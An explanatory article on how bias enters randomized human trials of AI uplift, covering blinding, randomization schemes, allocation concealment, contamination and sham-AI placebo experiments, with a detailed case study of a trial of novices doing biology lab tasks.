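# Blinding, randomization and grader bias in human trials of AI uplift

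## What an AI uplift trial is and where bias can enter

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model, and withhold it from the others. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare the results. Uplift is the change in performance that AI access causes, relative to how people perform with the tools they would otherwise use. It can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, instead use "AI evaluation RCT" (randomized controlled trial).

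A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that an AI system answers alone, costs less to run than a trial but doesn't measure how well people use the system. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer, and then even a very capable system helps little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience through eight weeks of biology tasks in the summer of 2025. About half had the leading chatbots of the time plus the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The models behind those chatbots did well on biology benchmarks, but only 5.2% of the people who had the chatbots finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

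### A trial of 100 novices

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 100 novices, people with no training in some technical field. That is close to the median of 110 participants in the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the researchers who ran them. Fifty novices get an AI system and the internet, and the other fifty get only the internet. These groups are called the AI arm and the control arm. Everyone has one day to write a plan for the same project, and experts then score each plan from 1 to 10. The AI arm averages 6 and the control arm averages 5, so the researchers report an uplift of one point.

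Without the control arm, the 6 would be hard to interpret, because novices with a search engine might also write plans that score a 6. Testing the same people before and after giving them the AI wouldn't solve this, since people get better at a task by doing it and the second score would mix the effect of practice with the AI's help. The control arm also determines what the uplift is relative to. The AI might add three points compared with people who have no tools, but nothing compared with people who can phone a specialist. Controls in real studies range from basic internet search to access to human experts, so two uplift figures are hard to compare without knowing what each control arm had.

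Randomization assigns people to arms by chance. If the novices chose their own arm, those comfortable with new technology might pick the AI, and they might have written better plans anyway. Random assignment produces arms that are, on average, alike before the task starts, as Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, part of a handbook for people who review medical studies. This holds both for things the researchers measured, such as earlier science courses, and for things nobody thought to measure, such as patience. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard reporting checklist for medical trials, lists two further advantages. Random assignment lets researchers calculate how likely luck alone is to produce a given difference, and this benefit applies fully to chatbot trials. It can also make it easier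 to hide who got what, for instance with a placebo, but chatbot trials benefit little from this.

### Random error and bias

"On average" leaves room for bad luck. In any single trial, a few unusually good writers may land in the same arm. It helps to split the result into parts:

measured difference = true uplift + bias + random error

Random error comes from luck and changes from one run of the trial to the next. Suppose individual scores in the invented trial have a standard deviation (a typical spread around the average) of 2 points. With 50 people per arm, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.4 points. If the researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 0.8 points of the long-run average. Four times as many participants would halve that margin.

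Hong and colleagues' trial had this problem. Four of 77 people in the AI arm and five of 76 in the control arm completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates (18.8% and 40.4%), and with so few successes the trial provided little evidence on its main question.

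Bias is a systematic error. If a biased study were repeated many times, its results would still be wrong on average, according to an older edition of the handbook from Cochrane, the organisation that reviews medical evidence. The 2019 paper *RoB 2*, which introduced Cochrane's current tool for judging trials, defines bias as a systematic deviation from the effect that a large trial without flaws would find.

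Suppose the true uplift in the invented trial is half a point, and the experts add another half point, on average, to the plans from the AI arm because those plans read so smoothly. With 100 participants, the researchers report an uplift of one point, give or take 0.8, a range that includes the true value. With 10,000 participants, they report one point, give or take 0.08, which excludes it. Adding participants narrows the range without correcting the experts' bias.

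Half a point can matter a lot because AI developers use these results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. The European Union's AI Act also requires evaluations of the most capable models, and laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations, of which uplift trials are one kind.

If the task in the invented trial stands in for something dangerous, an estimate that is too low may lead a company to release a model with weak safeguards because it believes the model adds little beyond a search engine. An estimate that is too high may lead the company to refuse help to students and scientists who would have used it harmlessly. Paskov and colleagues warn that underestimates can create false confidence and overestimates can create needless obligations, so researchers can't simply lean towards high numbers to be safe. When the task is ordinary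 office work, an estimate that is too high instead encourages hasty deployment and over-reliance, which Kelly and colleagues list among the harms of overestimating AI.

### Who knows the assignment, and when

Much of the bias in a trial comes from people who know something about the assignments, and it can start before any participant uses the AI. For example, a recruiter who can see that the next place on the list is in the AI arm might give it to a promising candidate and tell a weaker one that the study is temporarily full. The arms would then differ from the start, even if the list was perfectly random. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding each assignment from recruiters until the participant's enrolment is final.

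Blinding keeps a specified group of people from knowing who is in which arm after assignment. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, found that many readers of medical trials confuse it with allocation concealment. The practical difference is large because researchers can conceal the next assignment in any trial, but they cannot always blind.

Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report whether the participants, staff, graders and analysts in an uplift trial were each blind.

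Participants who know they have the AI may work harder, or they may put in less effort because they expect the AI to do the work. Participants who know they are in the control arm may be disappointed and try less hard, or they may drop out. Dropouts can make the uplift look smaller than it is. If the ten weakest writers in the control arm quit and the researchers exclude them from the comparison, the control average rises and the measured uplift shrinks.

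Staff run the sessions, answer questions and keep time. A staff member who hopes the AI arm does well can encourage its participants, give them a small hint or allow them five extra minutes, perhaps without noticing. Graders who know which arm a participant was in can let that affect the score. They might score work from the AI arm higher because they expect it to be better, or mark a plan down because they feel its author didn't really write it.

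Analysts can introduce bias even after all the scores are in, because they still have to decide what to do with a half-finished plan, whether to exclude a participant who left early, and which of several outcomes to put first. Hong and colleagues, for example, lowered the pass mark for one task after their trial had ended, because the original mark didn't suit the materials that participants had to work with. They did so before they learned which results belonged to which arm. An analyst who already knew could have picked a pass mark that made the AI look useful or useless.

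Medical researchers often summarize who was blinded with the term "double-blind", which is ambiguous. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of trial authors, covering 200 trials described as double-blind, that found 18 different combinations of blinded groups. About one in five of the trials had left participants, healthcare providers or data collectors unblinded. Lang and Stroup cite a study in which 91 physicians gave 17 different accounts of who is blind in a double-blind trial. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a 2021 review, reports that trial authors typically believed their own definition was the most widely used, which helps explain why the confusion lasts.

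A trial report can fix this by naming the groups that were blinded instead of using a label. Hong and colleagues, for example, blinded the investigator, the statistician, the data analysts and all the staff except two coordinators who collected samples. They also state that they did not blind the participants.

They had little choice. In a drug trial, the control arm can take a placebo, a tablet with no active ingredient that matches the real one in colour, shape, size and smell, so patients don't know which they got. Historians credit Benjamin Franklin with the first blinded experiment. He showed that mesmerism, a fashionable 18th-century healing technique, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they couldn't tell when he was applying it.

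Participants who use a chatbot can't be blinded to it, because the treatment is a conversation with it. Researchers can give the control arm a screen with the same layout and the AI features switched off, as Kelly and colleagues recommend. This removes differences that come from the interface, but participants can still tell that the AI is missing. Surgical trials have a similar problem, since surgeons and often patients know which operation took place. Researchers there usually blind the people who judge the outcome, for instance by sending photographs to an outside observer. Uplift researchers can try to blind their graders too.

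### Judged work and measured results

How much it matters to blind graders depends on what the trial measures. In the invented trial, the result is an expert's opinion of a piece of writing. Other trials use an instrument-measured outcome, which comes from a device, a clock or a fixed answer key and needs no expert to judge quality. Medical researchers have long made a similar distinction. Blinding the people who assess outcomes is especially important for something like pain, and is unlikely to matter for death from any cause. Evidence is mixed on how much a lack of blinding distorts results overall. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a number of studies in which unblinded trials tended to exaggerate a treatment's effect, and about as many that found no such pattern.

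Hong and colleagues relied mostly on instruments. Participants handed in samples under coded names, staff mixed the samples from both arms, and instruments measured them against set thresholds. An instrument gives the same reading whichever arm a sample came from, so this prevents most of the distortion a grader could introduce.

It does not address bias from the participants, who knew for eight weeks whether they had the AI and could have tried harder or quit because of it. The evidence on both is somewhat reassuring. Thirteen people in the AI arm and twelve in the control arm quit or missed too many sessions, and the two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration on a standard questionnaire. Self-reported effort is weak evidence, but a large gap in motivation would probably have shown up in one of these measures.

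Instruments also suit only some tasks. They can check a sample or a short answer that is either right or wrong, but a person has to judge a plan that is thorough in one part and foolish in another. The task format may also affect the size of the uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were far ahead on short-answer and coding tests but not on a long-form test.

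Written work can reveal which arm a participant was in, a further difficulty that drug trials mostly avoid. A blood-pressure reading looks the same whether the patient took the drug or the placebo. In the invented trial, the AI may have drafted half of the plan the expert is reading, and the plan's wording may reveal the arm even after the researchers remove the participant's name and the arm label.

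## Randomizing participants and hiding the next assignment

Blinding the graders does little good if the two arms already differed before anyone started work. Random assignment is supposed to prevent that, but some methods leave a large risk that the arms will differ by chance, and others let recruiters guess which arm a participant will join.

### Simple, blocked and stratified randomization

In simple randomization, researchers in effect toss a coin for each participant, so nobody can predict the next assignment, even after seeing all the earlier ones. But in small trials, the arms can differ a lot in size. With 16 participants, 11 or more end up in the same arm in about one trial in five.

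The people in the two arms can also differ. Suppose that half of all volunteers have taken a college science course, and that researchers assign n people to each arm. The gap between the arms, in the share of people who took the course, is zero on average. It varies from one random draw to the next with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/n + 1/n)) = √(0.5/n)

With 8 people per arm, the standard deviation is √0.0625 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points, which is the gap if five people in one arm and three in the other took the course. In about one trial in 13, the gap is 50 points or more, such as six people in one arm and two in the other. With 76 people per arm, the standard deviation falls to about 8 points, and a 50-point gap practically never happens.

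How much this distorts the result depends on how much the trait affects scores. If taking the science course adds two points to a plan that experts score from 1 to 10, a 25-percentage-point gap between the groups in the share who took it shifts the measured uplift by half a point.

A gap like this is random error, not bias, so a correctly calculated confidence interval already allows for it. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) reviewed 24 studies of how flaws in medical trials relate to their results. They found little evidence that trials whose arms differ at the start exaggerate effects on average, though only two small studies had examined this. But in a single trial with 16 people, a chance difference between the arms can still move the result away from the true effect.

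Hong and colleagues report that earlier studies of AI help with hands-on laboratory work were rare, and were either short or had ten or fewer participants. Their own larger trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for over a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Researchers therefore have good reason to get more out of a small sample.

Blocked randomization keeps the arms nearly equal in size by shuffling the assignments in small batches. With blocks of four, for instance, each block contains two AI places and two control places in random order, so the arms never differ by more than two people. The arms also stay balanced over time. This helps when enrolment takes months, because people who join late may know chatbots better than people who joined early.

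Stratified randomization balances traits between the arms. Researchers first sort participants by a trait they expect to affect the results, then randomize separately within each group. If eight of the 16 participants took the science course, blocks of four within each group put exactly four of them in each arm, which removes the 25-point problem. The blocks are essential because separate coin tosses within each group would leave the split as much to chance as before.

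Kelly and colleagues recommend this combination for AI trials with fewer than 500 people, with participants grouped by AI literacy and subject expertise. It can't balance unmeasured traits or handle many traits at once. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 groups, so a trial of 100 people would have about three per group, too few to fill a block of four.

Researchers also need to measure these traits before anyone learns their assignment. A participant who has just found out that they will work without AI might rate their own confidence lower, and the assignment would then have caused part of the difference recorded at the start. Kelly and colleagues suggest giving everyone a short practice task beforehand. Researchers can use the score to form the groups or to adjust the results afterwards for differences in skill.

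### Assigning teams, or giving everyone both conditions

In an office or a classroom, people in the control arm may benefit from someone else's AI. Kelly and colleagues give the example of an employee who shares AI-generated templates with coworkers who don't have access. This improves the coworkers' output and reduces the measured uplift.

Cluster randomization avoids much of this by assigning whole teams or classes to one arm. Its cost is statistical, because people on the same team tend to resemble each other. They have the same manager and the same habits, so a tenth team member adds less information than a stranger would. With teams of m people, researchers can estimate how many independent participants the trial is worth:

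effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between teams. With ten teams of ten people and ρ = 0.1, the 100 participants provide as much information as 100/1.9, or about 53, independent participants. With only five teams per arm, the arms can also differ substantially by chance. For a trait that half the teams have, such as an unusually good manager, the gap between the arms in the share of teams with that trait has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

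In cluster trials, recruitment can also introduce bias. If employees decide whether to take part after their team's assignment is public, keen AI users may sign up in the AI teams and decline in the others. Researchers can prevent this by enrolling people before randomizing the teams.

A within-person design instead has each person work both with and without AI. Each person serves as their own comparison, so it matters much less if the most skilled participants happen to land in one arm. In a trial of experienced programmers, for example, METR randomized individual coding tasks rather than developers.

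The gain in precision can be large. In the invented trial of 100 novices, individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, and comparing two groups of 50 gave a standard error of 0.4. If all 100 novices instead write two plans, one with AI and one without, and the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5, the standard error falls to 2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)/100) = 0.2 points. A trial with separate arms would need 400 people to reach the same standard error.

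People can't usually do the same task twice, so researchers need two tasks, and one may be harder. They should decide at random which task each person does with AI. They should also randomize the order, because people improve with practice. If half use the AI first and half use it second, practice helps both conditions equally.

Random order doesn't cancel everything, though. A novice who uses a chatbot for the first plan may learn how such a plan should look and apply that to the second plan, which they write alone. A novice who starts without AI gets no such lesson. Suppose the AI truly adds one point, practice adds half a point to everyone's second plan, and what people learn from the AI is worth another 0.4 points later on. The average scores would be:

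| Order | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Without AI, then with | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Plans written with AI average 6.25 and plans written without it average 5.45. The researchers report an uplift of 0.8, which is too low.

The error could also go the other way. People who have got used to the AI might put less effort into the task they do alone, which would make the AI look better than it is. In drug trials, researchers can often wait for a drug to leave the body before starting the next treatment, but participants don't lose knowledge that way.

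A partial check is to compare only the first plans. In this example that gives the right answer, 6.0 against 5.0, but it discards half the data, and the standard error returns to 0.4. Within-person designs therefore suit short tasks that teach little. They would make no sense for a trial like Hong and colleagues', in which novices spent eight weeks learning laboratory skills.

### How recruiters can guess the next assignment

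A random list protects a trial only if the recruiters who enrol participants don't know the next assignment. With some lists, recruiters can easily work it out without being shown the list.

Strict alternation assigns participants to the AI arm and the control arm in turn. It is the worst method because a recruiter who knows the first assignment can predict all the others.

Small blocks have a milder form of the same problem. If A is a place in the AI arm and C is a place in the control arm, a block of four can run AACC, ACAC or ACCA, or the same patterns with the letters swapped. In AACC, a recruiter who has seen two As knows that both remaining places are C. In ACAC and ACCA, the recruiter can deduce only the last place. All the patterns are equally likely, so the recruiter can deduce an average of (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3 places per block, or a third of all assignments.

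Recruiters can deduce a smaller share of assignments when blocks are larger. With k places per arm in each block, the average share is 1/(k + 1), which is a third in blocks of four and a quarter in blocks of six. Recruiters can also guess the assignments they can't deduce. In blocks of four, a recruiter who always guesses the arm with more places left will be right about 71% of the time overall, compared with 50% for random guessing.

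All this assumes that the recruiter knows the block size and the earlier assignments. A good placebo keeps the earlier assignments secret in a drug trial, but in an AI trial anyone who walks past a participant's desk can see whether there is a chatbot on the screen. Small blocks are therefore riskier in AI trials.

Predictable assignments can seriously bias a trial. Suppose half of the available novices are strong writers who score two points higher than the others, and a recruiter wants the AI to look good. When the next place is certain to be in the AI arm, the recruiter gives it to a strong writer, and when it is certain to be in the control arm, to a weak one. The recruiter fills the other places with people as they come. In blocks of four, two thirds of the AI arm will then be strong writers, but only one third of the control arm. That adds 0.67 points to the measured uplift even if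 the AI has no effect, and recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias.

Few recruiters would cheat so consistently. But a recruiter could do a weaker version without meaning any harm, for instance by asking a nervous candidate to come back next week because the next place is in the arm without help.

Researchers who follow Kelly and colleagues' advice to use blocks in smaller trials therefore need to hide the next assignment. They can vary the block size at random and keep the sizes secret, or have someone outside the recruiting team hold the list and release each assignment only after a participant has enrolled. The safest option, where practical, is to enrol everyone first and assign them all at once. Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to report who made the assignments, when they did so relative to enrolment, what software and random seed they used, and how they concealed the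 assignments.

### Medical evidence on poor concealment

Researchers have tried to measure how much concealment matters in medical trials. They collect trials on the same question, sort them by whether the published reports describe adequate concealment, and compare the apparent effects.

Researchers usually express the result as a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, such as death, in the treated arm and the control arm. If the outcome is bad, a value below 1 means the treatment helped. Suppose the well-concealed trials of a drug give an odds ratio of 0.80 and the poorly concealed trials give 0.72. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 gives 0.90, so researchers would say that the poorly concealed trials exaggerated the benefit by 10%.

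In 1995, Schulz and colleagues published the first study of this kind, which found that trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41%. praveenroy's *Methodological practices that increase risk of reporting errors in RCTs* cites this figure along with later results.

Those later results are smaller. *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials* reports that Wood and colleagues compared 804 trials and found an average exaggeration of 17%. Page and colleagues combined seven studies in 2016 and got 10%, with a ratio of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.97). *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 41 studies, puts the figure at 8%, with a ratio of 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97). Wang and colleagues rated the certainty of this finding as moderate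 and described the overestimates as modest. Trials that didn't generate a properly random list also exaggerated effects, by 7% in Page and colleagues' review and 6% in Wang and colleagues' survey.

The average exaggeration differs greatly between types of outcome. Page and colleagues found an exaggeration of 20% for outcomes that involve judgement (a ratio of 0.80, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.90) and almost none for deaths and other objective outcomes. Wood and colleagues found 31% for subjective outcomes and 9% for objective ones.

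This pattern is slightly odd, because a recruiter who steers healthier patients into the treated arm should improve its death rate as well as its pain scores. One possible explanation is that trials with poor concealment also tend to have unblinded assessors, who cause most of the exaggeration.

The data don't clearly support this explanation. Page and colleagues' review includes a dataset that combines seven earlier studies. In that dataset, adjusting for blinding and for how each trial generated its assignment list didn't reduce the exaggeration for subjective outcomes, which was 15% before the adjustment and 18% after. But the adjustment could only use what trial reports described about blinding, and the label "double-blind" doesn't reliably indicate who was actually blind.

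There are other reasons not to read these percentages as the effect of concealment alone. Nobody randomized trials to have good or bad concealment, and a team that was careless about concealment was probably careless about other things. Many of the studies put trials with unclear concealment in the same category as trials with bad concealment. As *Allocation concealment appraisal of clinical therapy trials* points out, some teams may have concealed their assignments properly and just not reported it. Counting their trials as badly concealed would make concealment look less important than it is.

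Some fields also show no clear effect. In nutrition trials, *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average, with a ratio of 1.00 and an interval of 0.96 to 1.04. A comparison of 198 physical therapy trials, *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, found effects that were 0.12 standard deviations larger in trials with inadequate concealment, but the interval of −0.06 to 0.30 included zero.

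The evidence suggests that poor concealment inflates results somewhat, probably by much less than the original 41%. An AI trial in which experts score written plans is more like the medical trials with subjective outcomes, so it may be more exposed to this bias than a trial that relies on instruments. This extrapolates from medicine, where the recruiters, participants and treatments are all different. But concealment takes little effort, so even a modest expected bias is enough reason to do it. Medical researchers often don't show that they concealed assignments properly. Of the 78 dental trials reviewed in *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, only seven reported a correct method.

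### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues' trial shows how a well-funded team handled these problems. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve in five basic laboratory tasks but not how.

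Before assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using chatbots, including those later assigned to the control arm. The researchers then assigned all 153 people in a single batch. Enrolment had already closed, so recruiters had no next assignment to guess.

The team stratified by session, assigning people who preferred mornings separately from those who preferred afternoons. They did this because the two arms worked in separate rooms, and each arm needed enough space in each session. They did not stratify by skill, education or experience with AI.

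An independent statistician made the assignments with a computer program. Such a program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same list, so a researcher could try many seeds and keep the list they like best. If half of the participants have some helpful trait and each arm has 76 people, the best of 100 lists would typically make the share of people with that trait about 20 percentage points higher in the AI arm than in the other arm. That list would still look honestly randomized.

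The team closed this loophole with the Randomness Beacon, a public service of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that publishes random numbers at fixed times. They registered in advance the publication times of the numbers they would use as seeds. Nobody could know those numbers beforehand or swap them afterwards, and an auditor can rerun the program to check the list.

The statistician uploaded the list directly into the study's database, which hid the assignments from the study staff. Hiding them mattered after enrolment too, because the staff would later assess the participants' work.

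Each participant had a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", that staff used in the laboratory, and a separate secret code for handing in samples. Someone who saw Wise Wolf using a chatbot would therefore not know which samples were Wise Wolf's. The two coordinators who collected the samples, called sample couriers, knew the assignments but had no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analysing the data. Staff processed the mixed samples in batches so that a sample's arrival time couldn't reveal where it came from.

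In one task, staff checked data files and figures that participants reported themselves, instead of taking the result straight from an instrument. That leaves a little more room for judgement, but much less than grading an essay would.

The randomization worked about as well as expected. The arms had 77 and 76 people, with similar scores for earlier biology experience (5.0 with AI and 4.4 without, on a 30-point scale). But a bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 12 people in the AI arm and only three in the control arm. The researchers compared the arms on dozens of characteristics, so one gap like this is unsurprising. The gap probably favoured the AI arm slightly, if it had any effect.

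The timing of the baseline surveys is a small weakness. Participants filled them in during the fifth session, when they already knew their arm and had started work. Assignment could change how they answer questions about their confidence or attitude to AI, though not whether they have a degree.

### What the result can and cannot rule out

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. They had chosen the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

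Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Whether that is right depends on what counts as large. In relative terms, the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. In absolute terms, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so a gain of more than about seven points is unlikely.

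Forecasters had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% success without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial is good evidence against a gain that large, at least for these novices and the chatbots of mid-2025.

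There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, a difference that could plausibly be due to luck (p = 0.059). When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed each of 21 steps. They also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this last analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

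The cell-growing task also shows why the analysis should include everyone. When the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference became statistically significant (p = 0.025). Random assignment made the full arms comparable, but the people who stayed may not be, because the AI could have affected which kinds of people kept coming back. The groups that remained could then differ for reasons unrelated to how well the AI helped them. Hong and colleagues rightly treated the full comparison as the main one and counted people who left as not having succeeded.

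### The reanalysis of the AI arm

The reanalysis *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on a popular view that such capable models had helped so little because laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't teach. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND collaborated on the reanalysis, using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

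One task required participants to choose the right materials from a list before doing any hands-on work. Choosing materials takes only knowledge and reasoning, so a chatbot should be good at it. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task. Based on those numbers, most people knew what to use but then failed at the lab work.

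However, the notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination and another four had used a wrong method. The remaining 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The 12 successes were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The transcripts showed that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice.

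So bad advice explains some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill, but it is hard to say how many. The comparison is no longer randomized, because it groups the 29 people by how well they did on an earlier step. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in general, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else.

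These figures also describe only the AI arm. In the control arm, 14 of 76 people completed the same task, slightly more than with AI. To find out whether the chatbots led people to worse choices than a search engine would have, someone would have to recode the control arm's notebooks the same way, ideally without knowing which arm each notebook came from. The recoding doesn't alter the main result, which depends on the finished samples.

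Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They think future trials could find more uplift. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year because models change faster than researchers can test them. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial.

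## Why participants know whether they have AI, and what that changes

Medical researchers can make a placebo because a tablet's active ingredient is separate from everything the patient sees and tastes. A chatbot's answers are both what participants see and what is supposed to help them, so a placebo chatbot would have to give useless answers. Participants would soon notice, for instance by asking about something they already know.

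A chatbot that gave plausible but wrong answers might fool people for longer. But it would also mislead them, so the control arm would do worse than with no chatbot, and the measured uplift would be too high. An older, weaker chatbot is a fairer substitute, but it still helps a little, so the trial would measure the difference between two chatbots. Some designs hide part of the treatment, such as which model a participant has, but people still know whether they are talking to an AI.

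### How this knowledge can change the result

An expectancy effect occurs when people's beliefs about a treatment change how they behave or what they report. A novice who believes the AI makes a hard task possible may keep going after a failure that would otherwise have made them quit, which raises the measured uplift. Another may trust the AI so much that they stop checking its answers, which lowers the measured uplift. The effect on questionnaires is easier to predict than the effect on performance, because people who expect help will probably report that they got it.

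Participants also guess what the researchers hope to find and may act on that guess, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who receives a chatbot at the start of a study about chatbots may use it more than they normally would, because that seems to be the point of the study. The extra use raises the uplift only if it helps. But a demand effect can easily inflate participants' ratings of the AI, because they can rate it highly without performing any better.

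People in the control arm may work harder to prove that they can manage without AI, which makes the uplift look smaller. This is known as the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Others may be discouraged, which makes the uplift look larger. For example, a student who volunteered to try a new AI system but got a search engine may do the bare minimum. Paying for good results should reduce this problem, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

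Cheating of this kind is called contamination. If a share c of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI arm does, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

In a drug trial, control patients usually can't get hold of the drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 control participants reported using AI, even though the researchers had blocked it on devices. This kind of cheating lowers the measured uplift. If 10 of 50 control participants use AI and benefit as much as the treatment group, a true uplift of one point is measured as 0.8.

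Researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring the control arm and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Some would then exclude those who broke the rules. That is risky because they may be the participants who were struggling most, and removing them would leave a stronger control arm. It is safer to keep everyone in the main comparison and use the admissions to estimate c.

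Some people in the control arm quit because they weren't given AI. Excluding them from the analysis shrinks the measured uplift if they are weak participants, as in the earlier example, but inflates it if they are capable people with better uses for their time.

When some people refuse to join at all, those who do join are still assigned by chance, so the comparison between them is fair. But if those who refuse are the people who rely on AI most and gain most from it, the trial will measure a lower uplift than it would have among everyone invited.

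### Experiments with sham AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief by telling people that they have AI help when they don't. This works best if the supposed AI runs in the background, so that participants have no answers to judge.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble words online. For their first experiment they recruited 369 people and analysed 255, after removing those who misunderstood the instructions or barely tried. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and another that it would read their stress through a webcam. A third group knew it had no AI. Everyone actually got the same 20 puzzles. The group told about the error-based AI expected to do better than the group without AI, but both groups solved 71% of the puzzles. The webcam group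 solved 68%, a difference that could easily be chance.

In a second experiment, each person solved 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 without it. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about three more with the AI. They did no better with it, but still rated it favourably afterwards.

The reported statistics for this result imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse with the sham AI to 6 points better, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. People who expected more from the AI tended to improve more with it (a correlation of 0.28), but Kosch and colleagues didn't randomize those expectations. Someone who did the AI half second, for example, might have correctly expected to do better because of practice.

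In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) did find a tiny difference in performance. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. Each person did this 200 times with an AI that supposedly adapted the pace to their stress, and 200 times with the AI supposedly off. About half the participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest read that it was unreliable and had made performance worse.

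Both groups expected to do better with the sham AI. The 58 participants with usable performance data answered 7 milliseconds (about 1%) faster with it and were slightly more accurate. Practice had a larger effect on speed, as participants were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

Only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI. But Kloft and colleagues asked this after revealing the deception, and some people may not have wanted to admit they had been fooled.

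The researchers then gave only the negative description to 90 people online, who again expected to perform better and faster with the AI. Those who first had to pass a test on the description were less optimistic and no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI. Careful instructions can therefore lower expectations somewhat, but people seem to arrive quite optimistic.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) found the same pattern with an ordinary computer mouse. In the study, 28 students clicked on targets under three conditions. In one, they knew that the mouse had no AI. In the other two, the researchers falsely claimed that an AI was correcting their movements, either by predicting them or by reading signals from a fake sensor on their free hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their expected performance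 3.6 without AI and about 5.6 with either supposed AI. Their speed and error rates barely changed. Workload and usability ratings didn't clearly differ either, but in interviews many students described the supposedly predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster".

| Experiment | Measure | With sham AI | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | Puzzles solved | 61.2% | 60.8% |
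| Kloft and colleagues | Letters correct | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Kloft and colleagues | Response time | 604 ms | 611 ms |
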